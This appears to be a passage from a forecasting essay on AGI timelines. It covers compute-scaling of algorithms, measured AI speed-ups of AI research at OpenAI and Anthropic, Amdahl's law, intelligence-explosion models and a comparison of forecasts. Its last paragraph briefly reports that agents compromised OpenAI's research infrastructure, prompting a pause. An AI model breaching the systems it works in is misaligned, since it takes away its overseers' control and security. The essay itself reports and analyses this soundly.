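The gap between two architectures can also depend on the size of the test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, in line with the 2023 trend for notable models, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers had reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350.

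The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so someone who had run only the smallest test would have seen a useful improvement but missed how large it would become. Most other changes the researchers tested, such as better activation functions, gave the same modest saving in compute at every size. They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two scale-dependent changes: the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data.

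One method can do worse than another in a small test and better in a large one. Suppose the removable error of method A is C^(−0.10) and that of method B is 1.26 × C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation in multiples of the smallest test. At C = 1, B has 26% more error, so a laboratory that could run only the smallest test would choose A. The two are equal at C = 100. At C = 1,000,000, B has 37% less error, and A would need 100 times as much computation to match it.

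This could hurt an outsider whose method resembles B, but it also casts doubt on the wins that TRM and AXIOM achieved with little computing power, since those methods might resemble A. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited computing power can stop people from discovering better algorithms as well as from using them.

Their figures are uncertain. The largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves over several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted formulas to historical results and found that such changes in slope contributed very little. Gundlach's team ran controlled experiments, which suit this question better, but tested only a few designs.

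*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such algorithms. If so, good small-scale methods may exist that hardly anyone has looked for, which makes this the most encouraging explanation for independent researchers. It resembles the hardware lottery, except that budgets rather than chips influence which methods get explored.

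### A test that both sides could accept

A convincing trial would give both methods the same training compute at four or more budgets, for example 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations. Each team would choose its own model size, and both would get the same data and tuning allowance. If another model generated some of the data, the compute used to do so would count toward the budget. Independent people would write the test tasks after the models were final. Each team would have to publish a prediction of its result before a last run at 10^23 operations.

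The curve from such a trial is more useful than any single score. If the alternative started behind but improved faster as compute increased, investors would have a reason to fund a larger run. If it started ahead but its lead shrank, it might still be useful for cheap devices, but it would be a poor candidate for AGI. The trial could follow RoboJEPA in predicting how larger versions of a system will perform, and HRM-Text in comparing systems at equal compute, though HRM-Text covered only one compute budget.

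A small company could afford the trial for a method that runs on GPUs. If a leading GPU costs $2 an hour and manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000. Twenty attempts at each of the four budgets would cost about $310,000 for each method, and the final run another $140,000.

Methods built for chips other than GPUs need a second measure, because an operation on a neuromorphic chip isn't equivalent to one on a GPU. It would be fairer to compare the energy and total cost needed to get the same result, with each method running on the hardware that suits it best. For systems that keep learning in use, the horizontal axis should be experience, measured as the hours on the job or games played before the system reaches a given standard. Tests of these systems should also measure how much they remember of the previous job.

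## How far AI speeds up the work, and what forecasters expect

Any estimate of how long AGI will take assumes how fast researchers work. A job of 100,000 person-years would take 10,000 people ten years, but it could take far less time if copies of an AI model did most of the work. Those copies could improve deep learning or look for a replacement for it. So someone who thinks that AGI needs a new technology, or that the field is understaffed, can conclude that AGI is far off only if they also expect AI to remain bad at research.

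### What the companies report

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would still work under human supervision.

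OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

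These are estimates from researchers' everyday use of agents. In September OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that it measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed a lot of the work that is hard to check. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve.

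The results vary a lot by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In the September figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning.

Researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time doesn't measure quality, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers credited to people, but they said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining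 insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

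### Is progress actually faster?

Agents could do a lot of work without making the next model arrive any sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing and computing data, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

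METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean the assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

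There is also a little experimental evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that a better model can make a large difference to a researcher who already has a good one. But the experiment compared only two AI models on one task with an easily measured result, so it doesn't show how much faster research as a whole is going.

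### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest comes to dominate. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. If it does the same for nine-tenths of the work, the figure is 5.3. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole would go only 2 times as fast in the first case and 10 times in the second. Brooks made a similar argument about programming tools.

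Under this law, if Claude did 26% of the work (Anthropic's figure) instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, compared with METR's 1.7. Both figures can be right, because Claude does help with the rest and its share has probably grown since August, but a speed-up of 1.7 needs a lot of that extra help.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. A commenter on Kwa's post about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers calculated that faster coding could at most double their code output if they had spent half their time on other work and that work is a strict bottleneck.

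The law limits the speed-up only while people keep a fixed share of the work. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share from 90% to 99% raises the total speed-up from about 9 to about 50. Progress could therefore look modest for a long time and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks. Those tasks will probably include deciding which results matter, because Epoch AI and METR found the models weakest at this. But even the best AI systems would have to wait for experiments to finish.

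### Can software improve itself without more chips?

Researchers call the most extreme possibility a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress by improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out when this would happen. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research done so far. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the speed of research. Each further doubling then takes

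2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress runs away until it reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months because good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The dividing line is an *r* of 1.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli takes into account that AI doesn't yet do all the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It has to become capable of more research tasks, because the tasks it can't do limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). It also has to get more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips can only run a fixed number of AI researchers. He estimates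 that the range of tasks is growing fast enough, but that the growth in efficiency is borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency contributed more to the uncertainty in that result than all other factors combined.

People who doubt that software can run away usually point to experiments. In a formula that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

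progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, ten times the labour with the same chips makes progress 3.5 times as fast. That may still overstate AI's effect, because the formula assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If some questions can only be settled by large experiments, adding labour alone will eventually stop speeding up progress.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the formula to question METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. In the formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast, so labour would account for just under half of the extra speed. Tadepalli infers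 the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, so the correction is plausible but not measured. It matters most for an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips, though in practice companies are still buying chips as fast as they can.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI also suggests a smaller effect than METR's. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the best coding agents. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much labour would slow progress by a factor of about 1.3, and losing that much computing by about 1.2, so the agents would speed up progress by about as much. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, but researchers who thought that agents made progress 1.7 times as fast should have been willing to give up more.

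Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, such as the transformer, are another possible obstacle. Past progress came partly from scaling up, which AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't do, so the historical record may make *r* look too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes too little in that time to distort the measurement much. He admits he is guessing about what companies do. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and James Tillman discuss the case for publishing the private company data that would settle such questions.

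Even a speedup much weaker than an intelligence explosion would affect when AGI arrives. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year instead of 11-fold, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. Growth that now takes three years would take about two.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the inference, common among sceptics, that AGI must be a long way off if LLMs can't become AGI. He asks how long we should expect to wait for another advance as big as the transformer, then nine years old, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

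He answers with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Suppose that an approach is *a* years old and will last another *T* years before the next big advance. If the present is a random moment in its reign, the fraction already over, *a*/(*a* + *T*), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *T* is less than *t* years whenever this fraction is more than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

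chance of the next advance within *t* years = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

The chance is 25% when *t* is a third of *a*, and 50% when *t* equals *a*. Alexander therefore estimates a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, the figures are a little over five years and 16 years. He concludes that even someone who insists that AGI needs a new paradigm should take its arrival in the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously.

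The same law leaves a 10% chance that a successor to the transformer takes more than 81 years, which Alexander doesn't dwell on. He calls the law a "useful upper bound" on the waiting time, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI is starting to help them. But his list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multilayer network in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who used the law in 1976 would have predicted a 50% chance of the next advance by 1985.

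That failure doesn't refute the rule. During the last quarter of any gap between advances, and only then, the next advance is no further away than a third of the time since the last one. So if we apply the rule at every moment in a gap, its 25% forecasts come true 25% of the time, whether the gap lasts seven years or 43. We therefore learn hardly anything by testing it on past breakthroughs. It matters more whether the present is unusual, and we know that it is. Money and researchers have poured into AI, which should bring the next advance closer, but most of that money goes into improving the transformer.

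Alexander's rule also gives a date for some big advance, but that advance may not be the one AGI requires. If AGI requires two advances of this size, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

He expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and the data centres now exist. This reasoning applies well to something like JEPA, which runs on the same chips, but poorly to a design like Overmann's, which would need new ones. He also thinks that if LLMs stall, the large companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about and then continue from there. If so, a change of technology would delay AGI very little and would probably not help an independent team build it first.

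### Comparing the forecasts

The large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, still gives some of the latest dates. It was the most recent large survey when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for full automation of labour had moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the survey didn't specify a technology or a level of effort.

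In a survey published in March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 from LLMs with continual learning added could reasonably have agreed with them, so the result isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The survey also predates nearly all the mathematical and ARC-AGI results that have since counted against the sceptics.

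Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends had central estimates in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a site that scores people's forecasts, estimates for AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even on questions that require some robotics. Forecasters there can allow for any technology, while the computing models assume that more computation will keep producing more ability. Sarma and colleagues add that no AGI forecast has yet come due, so nobody can say which method is better calibrated.

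The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the most detailed models. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought.

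By August they preferred a method that extrapolates how many times faster AI makes programmers, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

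The starting speed-up is uncertain. An earlier METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4. Starting from 1.1 moves the result to October 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. When the three forecasters combined this method with others, their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Eli Lifland, whose median was the latest, gave a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

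Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were much more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have as its only researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The biggest single reason they became more confident was METR's report on Anthropic. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November was less than 4%.

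| Forecast | Made | Event | Central date | Technology and effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, tasks | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Any technology, normal science |
| Survey, occupations | 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | Any technology, normal science |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | Deep learning, with chips as the main limit |
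| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2030 | Any technology |
| Lindy's law | 2026 | An advance as big as the transformer | 2035 | New technology, ordinary research |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 2027 to 2030 | Present trends, fastest feasible pace |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Present trends, AI doing more of the research |

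Other people changed their minds in the same fortnight. Dwarkesh Patel had recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

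Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they were all reacting to METR's report on one company. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, or if Anthropic simply had a good year, many of these forecasts will turn out too early together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that the updates go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, a futurist, had argued in September, before METR's report, that an intelligence explosion wasn't imminent, as Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

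The early dates also depend on how quickly AI improves at work that is hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model to separate two kinds of research judgment: picking small experiments that will also work at scale, and knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model. If both improve equally fast, the model forecasts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the forecast moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but it fits the weaknesses that Epoch and METR found. It delays AGI by less than two years because fast progress on the rest of the research makes up for much of the lost time.

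All the AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. OpenAI slowed down in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and the computing devoted to such models fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers used most of the freed chips to train other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.
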